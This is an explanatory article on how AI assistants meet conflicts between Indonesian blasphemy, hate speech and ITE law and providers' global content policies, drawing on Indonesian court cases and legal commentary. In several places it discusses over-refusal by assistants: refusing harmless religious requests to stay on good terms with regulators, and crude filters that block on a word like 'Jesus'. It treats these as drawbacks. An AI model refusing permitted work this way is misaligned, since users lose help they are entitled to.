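# How AI Assistants Should Handle Conflicts Between Indonesian Law and Global Content Policies

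## What is the conflict, and when does it arise?

An AI assistant is a chatbot or similar product that uses a language model to answer users' requests. Most of the best-known ones come from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each company writes a global content policy, a set of rules on what its models may produce, and applies it in every country. Indonesian law punishes some statements about religion, some online insults and some online incitement, and it allows the government to order online services to remove material. These laws and the companies' policies weren't written to fit together, and they conflict in some places.

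Suppose a user in Jakarta asks an assistant for a joke about Jesus's long hair to post on TikTok. The rules of OpenAI, a large American company, probably allow this. Its *Usage policies* (2026) ban harassment, defamation and hate-based violence, among other things, but include no rule on religious satire. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits content that demeans people because of their religion, which a mild joke about Jesus's hair doesn't obviously do.

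A joke much like this one sent someone to prison in Indonesia. Ratu Thalisa, a creator with more than 442,000 TikTok followers, was livestreaming when a viewer told her to cut her hair to look more like a man. She held up a picture of Jesus and told him to cut his. In March 2025 a court in Medan, on Sumatra, sentenced her to two years and ten months in prison, according to the BBC's *TikToker jailed in Indonesia for telling Jesus to cut his hair*. *Indonesian trans-influencer sentenced to two years in prison* (Gunawan, 2025) reports that she was convicted under the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (the ITE Law), which covers online speech. Thalisa improvised the line, but a user who got it from an AI assistant would have posted much the same words.

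On 28 October 2026, North Sumatra's cyber police named another content creator a blasphemy suspect, according to Liputan6's *Polda Sumut Tetapkan Seleb Tiktok Tersangka Penistaan Agama* (2026). *Medan man arrested for allegedly insulting Jesus during TikTok livestream* (Gunawan, 2026) describes a video that circulated widely and angered many viewers.

Still, "punishable" here means there is a risk of punishment, and that risk is hard to judge in advance. In February 2026 Jakarta police questioned the comedian Pandji Pragiwaksono for about seven hours over a Netflix special but did not name him a suspect at that point, according to The Jakarta Post's *Comedian Pandji Pragiwaksono summoned by police over Netflix show* (2026). A commentary from Jentera, an Indonesian law school, counted six police reports against him, some citing the Criminal Code's articles on religion. In his case and in Thalisa's,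 the police acted after offended people complained. Amnesty International, cited by the BBC, counted at least 560 people charged under the ITE Law for exercising free expression between 2019 and 2024, of whom 421 were convicted. That is very few people for a country of this size, but about three in four of those charged were convicted, so the risk of punishment depends mostly on whether a person is charged.

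An assistant has almost none of this information when the request arrives. It can't predict how far the joke will spread or who will take offence. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its own models rarely have information about the user's full situation or how the text will later be used.

### How a request becomes an answer or a refusal

Up to three parties shape what an assistant produces. The provider is the company that makes or runs the assistant. An operator is a business that builds its own product on the provider's model and writes instructions for it, such as a bank with a customer service bot or a publisher with a homework helper. OpenAI calls operators "developers". The user types the request. When someone uses ChatGPT directly, the provider is usually also the operator.

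The provider's policy first reaches the model through training. The company writes down the behaviour it wants, trains the model towards it and tests the result, but the match is never exact. OpenAI says that training can lag behind changes to the written rules, can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts them, and can't cover every situation that comes up with real users. So a model may refuse a joke that the policy permits, or write one that the policy forbids.

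The instructions in force during the conversation come next, and OpenAI ranks them by authority. "Root" rules are fixed and nobody can override them. OpenAI also sets the "system" rules, but it can vary them between products or types of user. The operator's instructions rank below those, followed by the user's and then by "guidelines", which are defaults that context alone can override. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. An Indonesian bank could therefore instruct its bot never to discuss religion, and the bot should then decline the haircut joke whether or not Indonesian law and OpenAI's content rules allow it. The bank could not permit hateful content about Christians, because a root rule bans it. OpenAI puts its instruction to respect applicable local law at the system level, so neither the bank nor the user can override it.

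The last stage is filtering. A provider or an operator can run separate software that checks requests before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user, and blocks any it flags. OpenAI mentions blocking specific requests and monitoring for unusual activity as precautions outside the Model Spec, and it also gives operators moderation tools.

A refusal in Jakarta is weak evidence that anyone has applied Indonesian law. The cause could be behavior learned in training, a line in the operator's instructions or a crude filter triggered by the word "Jesus", and the user usually can't tell which. Training is also harder to adjust for one country, because a change tends to affect users everywhere, while a provider can apply a system instruction or a filter to Indonesian users alone.

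### Three forms of conflict

The two sets of rules agree on a good deal of speech. If someone asks for a pamphlet urging violence against Christians, OpenAI's rules require a refusal and the Indonesian Criminal Code makes publishing the pamphlet a crime. There is also no conflict over the many requests that neither restricts. Conflict arises over the remaining requests and takes three forms that call for different responses.

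The haircut joke is an example of the law forbidding what the policy allows. Refusing would be cautious and would breach no prohibition on either side. But it has a drawback under OpenAI's own rules, which also tell its models never to refuse unless a rule requires it, and not to censor topics in ways that could shut some viewpoints out of public life. It is also far from clear that Indonesian law requires the assistant to refuse. *Half-hearted Progress* (Bagir, 2023) translates the Criminal Code's main article on religion as applying to a person who acts "publicly". A draft on a user's screen is not public in any ordinary sense, so on that reading the legal risk starts when the user posts the joke, after the assistant has finished its part.

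In the second form, the policy forbids what the law allows. Campaigning for a candidate is lawful in an Indonesian election, but OpenAI bans the use of its services for political campaigning and lobbying anywhere in the world. If a campaign volunteer in Surabaya asks for a leaflet that plays on the worries of young first-time voters, the model should decline, because the Model Spec prohibits political messages that exploit the traits of a particular group. If the volunteer asks for a general speech in praise of the candidate, the model may write it, although using it in the campaign would still break the usage policies. Nobody risks prison in this form of conflict, and the volunteer loses a convenience but can use another tool or write the leaflet by hand. The policy is open to criticism because a foreign company has narrowed political speech that Indonesia's lawmakers chose to permit.

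In the third form, the government orders a company to remove something or hand something over, and the company's policy conflicts with the order. For example, in late August 2025, protests over lawmakers' allowances and police brutality spread across Indonesia. The Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) then asked TikTok for data on its livestreams from 25 to 30 August, including traffic and the number and value of the gifts viewers had sent. Komdigi said it suspected that accounts linked to online gambling were making money from the broadcasts, according to Tempo's *Indonesia Ensures No TikTok Access Restriction for Citizens Despite Suspension*. The ministry summoned the company on 16 September and gave it a week to deliver all the data.

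The Jakarta Post's *Govt suspends TikTok registration over data sharing failures, ministry says* (2025) reports that TikTok supplied only part of the requested data, citing its internal procedures. On 3 October the ministry announced that it had suspended TikTok's registration, though people could still use the app. It lifted the suspension the next day, after TikTok had handed over daily traffic summaries, monetisation volumes and indications of violations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital lifted interim suspension of TikTok’s electronic system*. TikTok had followed its internal policy for a couple of weeks, but gave in within about a day of the announcement. For an AI assistant, a comparable order might demand the chat logs of users who had asked for help with protest slogans.

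In the other two cases, the company can satisfy both sides by declining to produce some text, but here it must either obey the order or defy it.

### Indonesia's religions and the rank of its laws

Indonesia has the world's largest Muslim population. The Home Affairs Ministry count cited in Worthy News' *Christianity grows by nearly 1% in Muslim-majority Indonesia* put the total population at 272 million; that figure is several years old and the number is higher now. Ministry data for 2024, quoted in doc.surf's *Religion in Indonesia*, give these shares:

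| Religion | Share of population, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Islam | 87.09% |
| Protestantism | 7.38% |
| Catholicism | 3.07% |
| Hinduism | 1.67% |
| Buddhism | 0.71% |
| Confucianism | 0.03% |
| Folk religions and others | 0.04% |

The first six are the "official" religions. The law calls indigenous and traditional faiths *kepercayaan*, or "beliefs". The state long treated them as less than religions, but in 2017 the Constitutional Court held that beliefs are "different but equal". Bagir explains that the drafters of the new Criminal Code, in force since January 2026, accepted civil society groups' proposal to add the word "belief" wherever the text mentions religion. A joke about an ancestral cult can therefore fall under the same articles as a joke about Jesus. The state does not recognise atheism.

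These proportions have some bearing on who gets into legal trouble. The BBC notes that most people found to have violated the ITE Law over religion have been members of minorities accused of insulting Islam. But the two Medan cases concerned Christianity, so an assistant that was careful only with jokes about Islam would misjudge the risk.

Indonesian rules are ranked, and a rule's rank determines what it can do. Republic of Indonesia's *Law Number 12 of 2011 on Legislation Making* (2011), which parliament has since amended twice, puts the 1945 Constitution at the top. Decisions of the People's Consultative Assembly come next, followed by statutes, which parliament passes with the president's approval. Emergency regulations that the president issues in place of a statute have the same rank as statutes. Government regulations, which carry out statutes, rank below these, followed by presidential,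 provincial and municipal regulations. Ministerial regulations are not on this list, but they still bind people if a higher rule orders them or the minister has authority over the matter.

The Criminal Code and the ITE Law are statutes, while the main rulebook for online services, Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 (MR5), ranks below them. Under Article 15 of the 2011 law, only statutes and, for minor penalties, regional regulations may contain criminal provisions, so Komdigi cannot use MR5 to make a joke a crime. A rule's rank also determines which court can review it. The Constitutional Court tests statutes against the Constitution, so a comedian would challenge a statutory speech offence there. The Supreme Court tests lower rules against statutes, so a company would go there to challenge a takedown rule in MR5.

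Komdigi's own job is to register online services and to order removals and blocks. It supervises companies. The police and prosecutors pursue individuals.

### Who is exposed to what

That division of labour makes it misleading to ask simply whether an assistant's answer is "legal in Indonesia". The user who posts the joke faces criminal liability: a police report, possibly detention, a trial and a sentence. The provider mainly faces regulatory duties, such as registering, removing material and supplying data, and the usual penalty for failing in them is a suspension or a block. (Whether a provider could also face prosecution for text that its model wrote is a separate question under the ITE Law.)

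A provider can meet all its duties to Komdigi while its user goes to prison over a joke that the assistant wrote. It can also refuse thousands of harmless requests to stay on good terms with the ministry, even though criminal law would have applied to almost none of them. Penalties can also be much heavier for users than for providers. TikTok's suspension lasted about a day, and the app kept working throughout, while Thalisa was sentenced to 34 months for a remark on the same app.

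OpenAI correctly reminds users that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements", but this leaves them to find out what the law requires. That is reasonable enough for a professional comedian with a lawyer, but less so for a teenager who takes a fluent, cheerful answer as a sign that a joke is safe to post.

An operator's legal position depends on how it uses the assistant. An Indonesian media company that publishes an assistant's text under its own name is in roughly the same position as a user. If it offers the assistant to the public as a service, it takes on duties like the provider's. Because its staff and offices are in Jakarta, the authorities can reach it much more easily than a company in San Francisco.

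## What do Indonesia's religion offences forbid?

Until January 2026, prosecutors usually charged people with insulting a religion under either the ITE Law or Article 156a of the old Criminal Code. The new Criminal Code replaces Article 156a with a chapter of six articles (300 to 305). The main one, Article 300, is narrower than Article 156a and has a lower maximum sentence. This may not help people who post online much, because a separate article covers posting and keeps the old maximum of five years.

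### From Article 156a to Article 300

Article 156a dates from 1965, when President Sukarno issued the decree now known as the 1965 Blasphemy Law. Article 4 of the decree added the offence to the Criminal Code that Indonesia had inherited from the Dutch. Indonesia's parliament, the DPR, reproduces the text in a summary of a later court challenge. The offence applied to anyone who deliberately and publicly expressed certain feelings or committed certain acts. Under the official note, it covered speech, writing and other conduct.

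The table shows the old article beside the new ones that matter most for speech. The wording of the new articles follows an English translation, *Criminal Code* (2024).

| Provision | Act | What the act is aimed at | Must it be public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Article 156a(a) | Expressing feelings, or doing something, hostile, abusive or defamatory | A religion followed in Indonesia | Yes | 5 years |
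| Old Article 156a(b) | Expressing feelings, or doing something, so that people follow no religion | Adherence to any religion based on belief in one God | Yes | 5 years |
| Article 300 | Acting with hostility; expressing hatred or hostility; inciting hostility, violence or discrimination | A religion, other people's beliefs, or groups defined by religion or belief | Yes | 3 years or a category IV fine |
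| Article 301 | Spreading a text, picture or recording that contains an Article 300 offence | Same as Article 300 | The person must intend the public to know the contents | 5 years or a category V fine |
| Article 302(1) | Inciting someone to follow no religion or belief | Adherence to a religion or belief followed in Indonesia | Yes | 2 years or a category III fine |

The maximum fines in categories III, IV and V are 50 million, 200 million and 500 million rupiah. The later *Undang-Undang Nomor 1 Tahun 2026 tentang Penyesuaian Pidana* (2026) adjusts criminal provisions in the Code and other statutes, so anyone who quotes a maximum to a user should check the current consolidated text.

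The change that matters most for jokes is the removal of the words "abuse" and "defamation", which could be interpreted very broadly. In 1990 the tabloid *Monitor* published a poll of the figures its readers most admired, in which the Prophet Muhammad came eleventh. The editor, Arswendo Atmowiloto, went to prison under Article 156a, although the paper had only reported how its readers voted. Asking an AI assistant for a similar ranked list would be an ordinary request.

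Under Article 300, a prosecutor has to show hostility, hatred or incitement. Bagir, a scholar of religion at Gadjah Mada University, thinks the drafters took the new terms from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He sees this as an advantage because Indonesian judges could draw on years of rulings from courts elsewhere on what incitement means. He also welcomes the removal of the phrase "expressing feelings", which made the offence depend on something subjective.

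A joke about Jesus's hair can be rude without expressing hatred of Christianity, so on an ordinary reading it should fall outside Article 300. But the article doesn't define hostility, and a prosecutor could argue that ridicule is a form of it. CRCS UGM's *Menuju KUHP Baru* describes a seminar where a speaker named Nurhidayah pointed out that Article 300 contains three separate offences: hostile acts, hostile statements and incitement. Other articles refer back to Article 300 without specifying which offence they mean. Unless the indictment specifies which, a defendant could have to answer all three charges over a single joke.

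The biggest criticism of Article 300 is that it protects religion and belief themselves as well as people. A typical hate speech law protects only people, so "drive the Christians out of this street" would be an offence and "the Trinity makes no sense" would not. Under Article 300, a prosecutor can at least try to prosecute the second remark too. Bagir regards this as the mark of a blasphemy law, even though the word "blasphemy" no longer appears. In June 2022, Komnas Perempuan, the national commission on violence against women, asked for religion and belief to be removed from the article. A coalition of advocacy groups repeated the request that autumn, but the drafters ignored both.

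Asfinawati, a criminal law lecturer at Jentera, makes the objection more bluntly in an interview for CRCS UGM's *Mengupas Pasal Karet terkait KBB dalam KUHP Baru*. She asks how anyone could prove violence against a religion, since a religion has no body. She contrasts the article with the Code's definition of theft, which refers to taking an object that belongs to someone else and leaves judges little to argue about.

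Prosecutors can also bring a case under Article 300 without a complaint from a victim, which they can't do for ordinary defamation under the Code. Komnas Perempuan sought a complaint requirement for Article 300, with mediation before any prosecution, but was unsuccessful. A comedian who insults a named priest therefore can't be prosecuted for defamation unless the priest complains, but the police can pursue a joke about the priest's religion even if no one objects to it.

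The official note to Article 4 of the 1965 law exempted objective, scholarly accounts of a religion that took care to avoid hostile or insulting wording. Article 300, as worded, should also permit a neutral account of why Muslims reject the Trinity, since such an account is neither hateful nor an incitement to anything. Neither article's text supports an assistant in refusing to give such an account just because it concerns religion.

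### Posting, sharing and Article 301

Article 301 is the provision most likely to matter to someone who uses an assistant to write for the internet. It covers anyone who broadcasts, displays or plays material containing an Article 300 offence, and it expressly includes "disseminating through the means of information technology". Posting a hateful slogan on TikTok therefore still carries the old maximum of five years, although a judge can now impose a fine instead of prison. The reduction to three years applies to offline speech, such as shouting the slogan in a market.

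The article applies regardless of who wrote the material. A user who posts text copied from a chatbot has spread a "writing", just as if they had drafted it themselves or forwarded it from a friend.

The requirement of intent might offer some protection, depending on how judges read it. The English translation refers to an intention that the contents "will be known or better known by the public", which almost everyone who posts publicly has. Asfinawati wants a much stricter reading, in which the phrase "with the intention" excludes anyone who did not mean to incite violence or discrimination. Her reading would protect more speakers, but judges would have to add a requirement that the words of the phrase don't contain.

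Journalists have good reason to want her reading, because a reporter who quotes a preacher's hateful sermon wants the public to know what the preacher said, which satisfies the literal test. The same problem arises if a news site asks an assistant to translate the sermon. A useful translation has to contain the hateful words, and publishing it with clear context seems far from what the drafters were worried about. Under the literal reading, the editor would be relying on the prosecutor's good sense not to bring charges. A person convicted under Article 301 may also lose the right to practise a profession if they committed the offence in the course of it and within two years of a final conviction for the same offence.

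### Persuading people to have no religion

The first paragraph of Article 302 forbids publicly inciting someone else to have no religion. The second forbids using violence or threats to make a person abandon or change religion, and carries a maximum sentence of four years. Bagir shows that some press reports were wrong to describe the article as a ban on apostasy, meaning leaving one's religion. Under the official note, the first paragraph does not restrict anyone from converting to another religion or belief that exists in Indonesia. A Muslim can therefore convert to Catholicism, and a user can ask an assistant how to do so.

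Atheism is treated worse, which Bagir traces to Indonesia's long-standing hostility to communism, since many people there equate communists with atheists. Asfinawati asks why the Code forbids inciting people to leave religion but not inciting them to join one, and concludes that the drafters saw having a religion as a duty, although the Constitution treats it as a right. The new maximum sentence of two years is, however, well below the five years available under Article 156a(b).

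It is unclear how much argument amounts to incitement. Asfinawati takes the word to mean repeated conduct. If she is right, a student who publishes one essay on the problem of evil has little to fear from Article 302, while someone who runs a months-long campaign urging Indonesians to give up religion has more. Whether or not she is right, an assistant that explains the arguments against God's existence to one curious person is not inciting anybody in public.

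Petitioners have already asked the Constitutional Court to review the article's first paragraph, and their lawyer presented a revised petition on 26 January 2026, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Petitioners Revise Petition Challenging Incitement Article in the Criminal Code* (2026).

Articles 303 to 305 mostly concern conduct around worship, such as making noise near a place of worship during a service, breaking up a religious meeting by force, or damaging a temple. Two of the offences could apply to speech. Article 304 allows up to a year in prison for publicly insulting someone who is conducting or leading worship, so a mocking caption on a clip of an imam at prayer might qualify. Article 305 covers anyone who "desecrates" a place or object of worship. Asfinawati would limit "desecrates" to physical soiling, because almost any disrespectful remark or image could count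 if the word were read metaphorically.

### What is left of the 1965 Blasphemy Law

The new Code repeals only Article 4 of the 1965 law, which created Article 156a. Articles 1 to 3 remain in force. Article 1 forbids publicly promoting an interpretation of a recognised religion that "deviates" from its central teachings. Article 2 lets the religious affairs minister, the home minister and the attorney general jointly order a person or group to stop, and lets the president ban an organisation on their advice. Anyone who then continues faces up to five years in prison under Article 3.

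A speaker can commit these offences without being hostile to anyone. Most of the people at risk are sincere believers who follow a version of their religion that its mainstream authorities reject.

The best-known example is the Ahmadiyya, a movement that began in nineteenth-century India and whose followers consider themselves Muslims. Many of them regard its founder, Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, as a prophet, which other Muslims reject because they hold that Muhammad was the last one. In 2008 the government issued a joint decree ordering Ahmadis to stop spreading such teachings. A later circular explained that the decree applied only to Ahmadis who "claim themselves to be Muslims", according to Aid to the Church in Need, a Catholic charity that monitors religious freedom. Breaching the decree counted as an offence under the 1965 law and Article 156a. The repeal of Article 156a leaves the offence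 under the 1965 law in place.

This part of the law is hard for a content filter to apply. An Ahmadi user in West Java might ask for a friendly leaflet inviting other Muslims to consider Ghulam Ahmad's teachings. The leaflet would contain no slurs or threats, so a system trained to detect religious hatred should allow it. The user could still be prosecuted under the 1965 law, while a vicious leaflet against the Ahmadiyya would be a problem under Article 300. A filter also can't tell from the text alone which teachings count as deviant, because that depends on decisions by religious authorities and ministers. A neutral explanation of what Ahmadis believe raises neither legal problem, because it promotes nothing.

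Opponents have tried several times to get rid of the law. In 2009 human rights organisations and public figures, including former president Abdurrahman Wahid, asked the Constitutional Court to strike it down. The Court refused in April 2010, by eight votes to one, in Decision 140/PUU-VII/2009. The majority relied on a clause of the Constitution that allows limits on rights to protect religious values and public order. They distinguished between holding a belief, which the state may not restrict, and publicly promoting a deviant version of a religion that other people follow. They also feared that without the law offended believers would turn to vigilantism. They accepted that the wording needed revision but left that to parliament.

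Justice Maria Farida Indrati dissented. She argued that the law came from an earlier constitutional order and fitted poorly with the human rights guarantees Indonesia adopted after the fall of President Suharto. She also thought it had, in practice, encouraged arbitrary treatment of minorities.

The majority's argument about public order is weaker than it looks. Accusations of blasphemy have started riots in Indonesia, but if the risk of a riot is a reason to punish the speaker, a group can get speech punished by threatening to riot, and small minorities can't make that threat credibly. Amnesty International's *Prosecuting Beliefs* (2014) notes that the UN Human Rights Committee considers blasphemy laws incompatible with the treaty it oversees, and SAFEnet (2024) lists the 1965 law and the Ahmadiyya decree among the committee's concerns about Indonesia. The Court has kept its position. It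 rejected a challenge by Ahmadis in 2018 and found another from 2023 inadmissible, according to DPR's summary of the latter case.

### What people have gone to prison for

The most famous defendant is Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, known as Ahok, Jakarta's first Christian governor in more than half a century. In September 2016 he told an audience that some of them might not vote for him because people had deceived them with a verse of the Quran. He meant Al-Maidah 51, which some clerics interpret as forbidding Muslims to choose non-Muslim leaders. A short clip of the speech spread on Facebook, and huge street protests followed. Prosecutors asked for a suspended sentence on a lesser charge, but in May 2017 the judges convicted him under Article 156a and sentenced him to two years in prison. ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation, called for his release and for the repeal of Article 156a and the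 1965 law.

Ahok said he was criticising the people who used the verse, and many observers saw his prosecution as political. The case of Meiliana, a Buddhist woman of Chinese descent in North Sumatra, was not tied to an election. In 2016, in a shop, she complained to a neighbour about the volume of the local mosque's loudspeaker. As the story spread, people retold it as an attack on the call to prayer, and a mob damaged Buddhist temples. A Medan court sentenced her to 18 months under Article 156a in 2018, and the Supreme Court upheld the sentence, as International Christian Concern's *Updated Blasphemy Regulations Set to Take Effect in Indonesia* (2025) reports without naming her. Her sentence was longer than those of the rioters who went to court, who got a few months at most, which is close to the outcome that critics of the 2010 ruling would predict.

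Prosecutors have often preferred the ITE Law for online cases. Alexander Aan, a civil servant in West Sumatra, wrote on Facebook in early 2012 that God does not exist. *Kebijakan Penerapan Tindak Pidana Penistaan Agama Di Indonesia* includes his post among its examples of divisive content. Prosecutors also accused him under both parts of Article 156a, but the court convicted him of spreading religious hatred under the ITE Law and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Lina Mukherjee, a Muslim TikTok creator, filmed herself in 2023 saying "bismillah" ("in the name of God") before eating pork, which Islam forbids. A court in Palembang sentenced her to two years in prison and fined her 250 million rupiah under the ITE Law. Ratu Thalisa's 34-month sentence for the haircut remark was also under this law.

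Commercial writing can also lead to a criminal investigation. *Blasphemy law in Indonesia* mentions an offer of free alcohol to customers named Muhammad or Maria. The bar chain Holywings ran this promotion in 2022, and police named six of its employees as suspects. An operator's AI assistant could write a similar promotion even if no one involved meant to discuss religion.

One of these people disputed the use of a verse, one complained about noise, one denied God's existence, and one said a prayer over forbidden food. A list of banned words would have missed most of these remarks. In each case, many people heard about the remark and some were angry enough to demand action.

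Some of these cases might have ended differently under the new articles. Meiliana's complaint expressed no hatred of Islam and incited nobody, so a court that applied Article 300 faithfully should acquit her. Ahok would also have a good defence, although a hostile judge might treat an accusation of deceit as an expression of enmity. Many Muslims find it disrespectful to say a blessing over pork, but it is hard to describe that as incitement. Aan's post could fall under Article 302, and his best argument would be that a statement of disbelief doesn't urge anybody else to do anything.

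A better Article 300 wouldn't have helped most of the online defendants if prosecutors had kept using the ITE Law. Clooney Foundation for Justice's *Protecting Online Speech in Indonesia* (2025) explains that the ITE Law's hate speech provision, Article 28(2), has a reputation as a "rubber" article, meaning one loose enough to cover almost anything. The case of the TikTok creator whom North Sumatra police named as a suspect in October 2026 may be an early sign of which law they now prefer. The reports against Pandji Pragiwaksono are weaker evidence, because anyone can file a police report.

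### Is the new law narrower or wider?

Bagir argues that Article 300 is weaker than Article 156a in both its definition and its penalty, but that the reform is only half finished because Articles 1 to 3 of the 1965 law remain in force. Tim Lindsey, a scholar of Indonesian law, is more pessimistic. He wrote in December 2022 that the new Code "will strengthen and expand the bases" for persecuting religious minorities. Observatoire international du religieux's *Islamism, Blasphemy, and Public Order in Contemporary Indonesia* quotes this judgement with approval.

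Articles 303 to 305 largely carry over the old Code's separate offences of disrupting worship, mocking clergy at work and insulting objects of worship. International Christian Concern, an advocacy group for persecuted Christians, points out that the blasphemy provisions grow from one article to six, but this count is a poor measure because it makes those old offences look new. Some of these articles could help minorities, as Asfinawati acknowledges, since a congregation can now point to a five-year offence if a mob breaks up its service.

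Other evidence supports Lindsey's view better. The new articles protect indigenous beliefs as well as religions, which is fairer but also widens the range of beliefs a person can offend against. Article 301 sets a heavier penalty for online speech. An Indonesian Christian whom International Christian Concern interviewed under the name "Andreas" thought the drafters had social media in mind, and he accepted some need for rules because hateful posts can spread so fast. He also worried that parts of the text could still be interpreted in favour of the majority religion.

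From the wording alone, Bagir has the stronger case on mockery and criticism, because removing "defamation" takes away the term that best fitted most of the defendants above. But a court used Article 156a to jail a woman for complaining about a loudspeaker, which its wording never required. Nella Sumika Putri, a criminal law lecturer at Padjadjaran University, told CRCS UGM that nobody can call an article "rubber" on theory alone; judges must first reach different verdicts from the same text. By that test, it is too early to say whether Article 300 is rubber.

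Judges seem aware of the danger. At a discussion reported by CRCS UGM, Supreme Court justice Yohanes Priyana said that Articles 300 to 305 could themselves lead to public uproar. He urged judges to apply the Code restoratively, repairing relations between the offender, the victim and the wider community. He also reminded the audience that criminal law doesn't allow judges to extend an offence by analogy. If trial courts follow him on that, they probably won't interpret "hostility" to include "defamation".

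Bagir would also like formal guidelines for police and prosecutors, modelled on UN guidance about when speech amounts to incitement. Relief from the Constitutional Court could take much longer. The new Code faces many challenges there, but a disputed provision stays in force until someone wins a case against it, which can take years, according to Simon Butt's *Constitutional Disobedience by Statute* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

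## What does the ITE Law add, and who answers for text an assistant wrote?

The ITE Law adds much less than it used to. Prosecutors relied on it for most of the prison sentences over online remarks about religion, but its three main speech offences lapsed on 2 January 2026, when the new Criminal Code took effect. The Code has its own versions, some narrower, and also revives the offences of insulting the president and state institutions. None of these offences deals specifically with text that an AI assistant wrote. The person who makes the text public is the most likely to be held responsible for it, but responsibility is harder to determine when an assistant posts by itself.

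### The three offences and what replaced them

Parliament amended the ITE Law for the second time in January 2024. The notes to the official text, Republik Indonesia (2024), admit that conflicting readings of the older articles had exposed people whom those articles should never have reached. The amendment rewrote the offences, and the Code has since replaced them:

| ITE Law article | What it punished | Maximum penalty | Successor in the Criminal Code | Maximum prison term online |
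|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27A | Deliberately attacking another person's honour by accusing them of something, with the intention that the public should know | 2 years and/or 400 million rupiah; 4 years and/or 750 million for slander | Articles 433, 434 and 441 | 2 years; 4 for slander |
| 28(2) | Deliberately and without right sending material that incites or influences others, so that hatred or hostility arises over race, ethnicity, religion, sex, disability or similar traits | 6 years and/or 1 billion rupiah | Article 243; Articles 300 and 301 for religion | 4 years; 5 for religion |
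| 28(3) | Deliberately spreading a report the person knows to be false, which causes unrest | 6 years and/or 1 billion rupiah | Article 263 | 6 years |

Slander here means an accusation that the speaker knew was untrue and couldn't prove when given the chance. The defamation penalties are the same as before because the Code sets 18 months for written defamation and three years for slander, then adds a third when someone uses information technology.

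Article II of the 2024 amendment kept all three offences in force only until the new Code applied. Article 622 of the Code, as revised by Republik Indonesia (2026), the law that adjusted criminal provisions, repeals Article 28(2) by name. It also repeals Article 27(3), an old defamation article that 27A had already replaced, but it doesn't list 27A or 28(3). An article on Komdigi's legal website likewise counts 27(3) and 28(2) among the provisions the Code revokes. A prosecutor could argue that 27A and 28(3) survive because nobody repealed them, but the argument is weak, since Article II is explicit about when they end.

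Under Article 3 of the Code, courts apply the new law to posts from before 2026 unless the old one is better for the defendant. If the new law no longer treats the act as a crime, the authorities must drop the case and release anyone already serving a sentence for it.

Article 243, the successor to 28(2) under Article 622, leaves out religion and applies only if the post leads to violence against people or property, which 28(2) never required. Religious hatred therefore falls under Articles 300 and 301. The 2026 adjustment law amended Article 300 after much of the commentary on the Code, including Bagir's, was written. The article no longer protects religions and beliefs themselves. It covers hostility, hatred and incitement only when they target other people or groups because of their religion or belief. A new second paragraph exempts objective or scholarly statements about a religion, and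 statements confined to the speaker's own circle, if the speaker tries to avoid hostile wording.

This answers the main objection to the article. Saying "The Trinity makes no sense" criticizes a doctrine, so it should now be lawful. The haircut joke was about Jesus, not Christians, so Ratu Thalisa would have a good argument under Article 3 if she is still serving her sentence. A prosecutor could reply that mocking Jesus shows hostility to Christians, and Indonesian courts have accepted weaker arguments.

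On false news, the Code is in one respect wider than the ITE Law. Unlike Article 263, Article 264 doesn't require the person to know that the report is false. It sets a sentence of up to two years in prison for anyone who broadcasts uncertain, exaggerated or incomplete news, knowing that such news causes unrest. Many AI summaries of breaking stories could fairly be described as uncertain, exaggerated or incomplete. In March 2024 the Constitutional Court struck down a 1946 provision with wording very similar to Article 264's.

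### What the Constitutional Court excluded in 2025

For years the Court left the ITE Law's speech articles intact. In decision 36/PUU-XX/2022, it held that the defamation and hatred articles caused no legal uncertainty. It changed course in two decisions on 29 April 2025.

Daniel Frits Maurits Tangkilisan, an environmental campaigner, brought the case that led to Decision 105/PUU-XXII/2024. A court in Jepara, Central Java, had convicted him over a Facebook comment about shrimp farm pollution, and a higher court then acquitted him. The Constitutional Court held that "another person" in Article 27A does not include government institutions, groups with a particular identity, corporations, professions or public offices. It also held that the accusation must describe an act that lowers someone's reputation. The Court limited Article 28(2) to material that in substance spreads hatred of an identity,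 deliberately and in public, and that creates a real risk of discrimination, hostility or violence.

In decision 115/PUU-XXII/2024, the Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi) ruled on a challenge to several articles, including Article 28(3). It held that "unrest" in that article means disorder in physical space, not in digital space. The law's official note already defined it this way, but the ruling made that limit part of the offence. A false rumour that set off ten thousand furious comments but no physical disturbance was therefore outside the article.

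Suppose a user had asked an assistant in mid-2025 to write a post calling a palm oil company a polluter. After these rulings, the company could not have been the victim of an Article 27A offence. A post naming its director and accusing them of bribery would still have been risky.

The two decisions interpret articles that have since lapsed, so their value now depends on how closely the Code follows them. The Code mostly follows them on defamation. The official note to Article 433, in the 2026 adjustment law, limits the offence to attacks on individuals and excludes insults to government institutions and groups of people. Article 243, on ethnic hatred, goes further than the Court did because it requires actual violence. Article 300, on religious hatred, doesn't require a real risk of harm, so a defendant would have to persuade the judge to apply that test. For "unrest", the Code's notes refer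 to a definition attached to another article, so a trial judge will probably start there. The Court based its reasons on the Constitution, which hasn't changed, and defence lawyers will surely cite them. But judges don't have to apply a ruling on one article to a different one.

### Insulting the president and state institutions

The defamation provisions exclude government institutions, but the Code protects some of them separately. Article 218 punishes publicly attacking the honour or dignity of the president or vice-president with up to three years in prison, and Article 219 raises the maximum to four years for material spread online. Articles 240 and 241 punish insults to the government or a state institution with up to 18 months in prison offline and three years online, and more if unrest follows.

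Al Fitrah, Bima and Ramadani (2026), in *Peran Mahkamah Konstitusi dalam Menguji Konstitusionalitas KUHP Baru*, point out that these offences are hard to reconcile with earlier rulings. The Constitutional Court struck down the old Code's articles on insulting the president in 2006 and on hostility to the government in 2007. The drafters responded by making the new offences depend on a complaint. The president or vice-president must complain personally in writing, and for an institution, its head must complain. Supporters can't start a case themselves, which is a real improvement on the religion offences, where anyone can file a report.

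Article 218 also exempts statements made in the public interest or in self-defence, and the Code's notes distinguish insult from criticism. If an assistant drafts an essay arguing that the president's free school meals programme wastes money, the essay is criticism on any sensible reading. A limerick that calls the president a thief and a dog is closer to insult. Most political satire falls between these two examples, and the Code contains little guidance on how to classify it.

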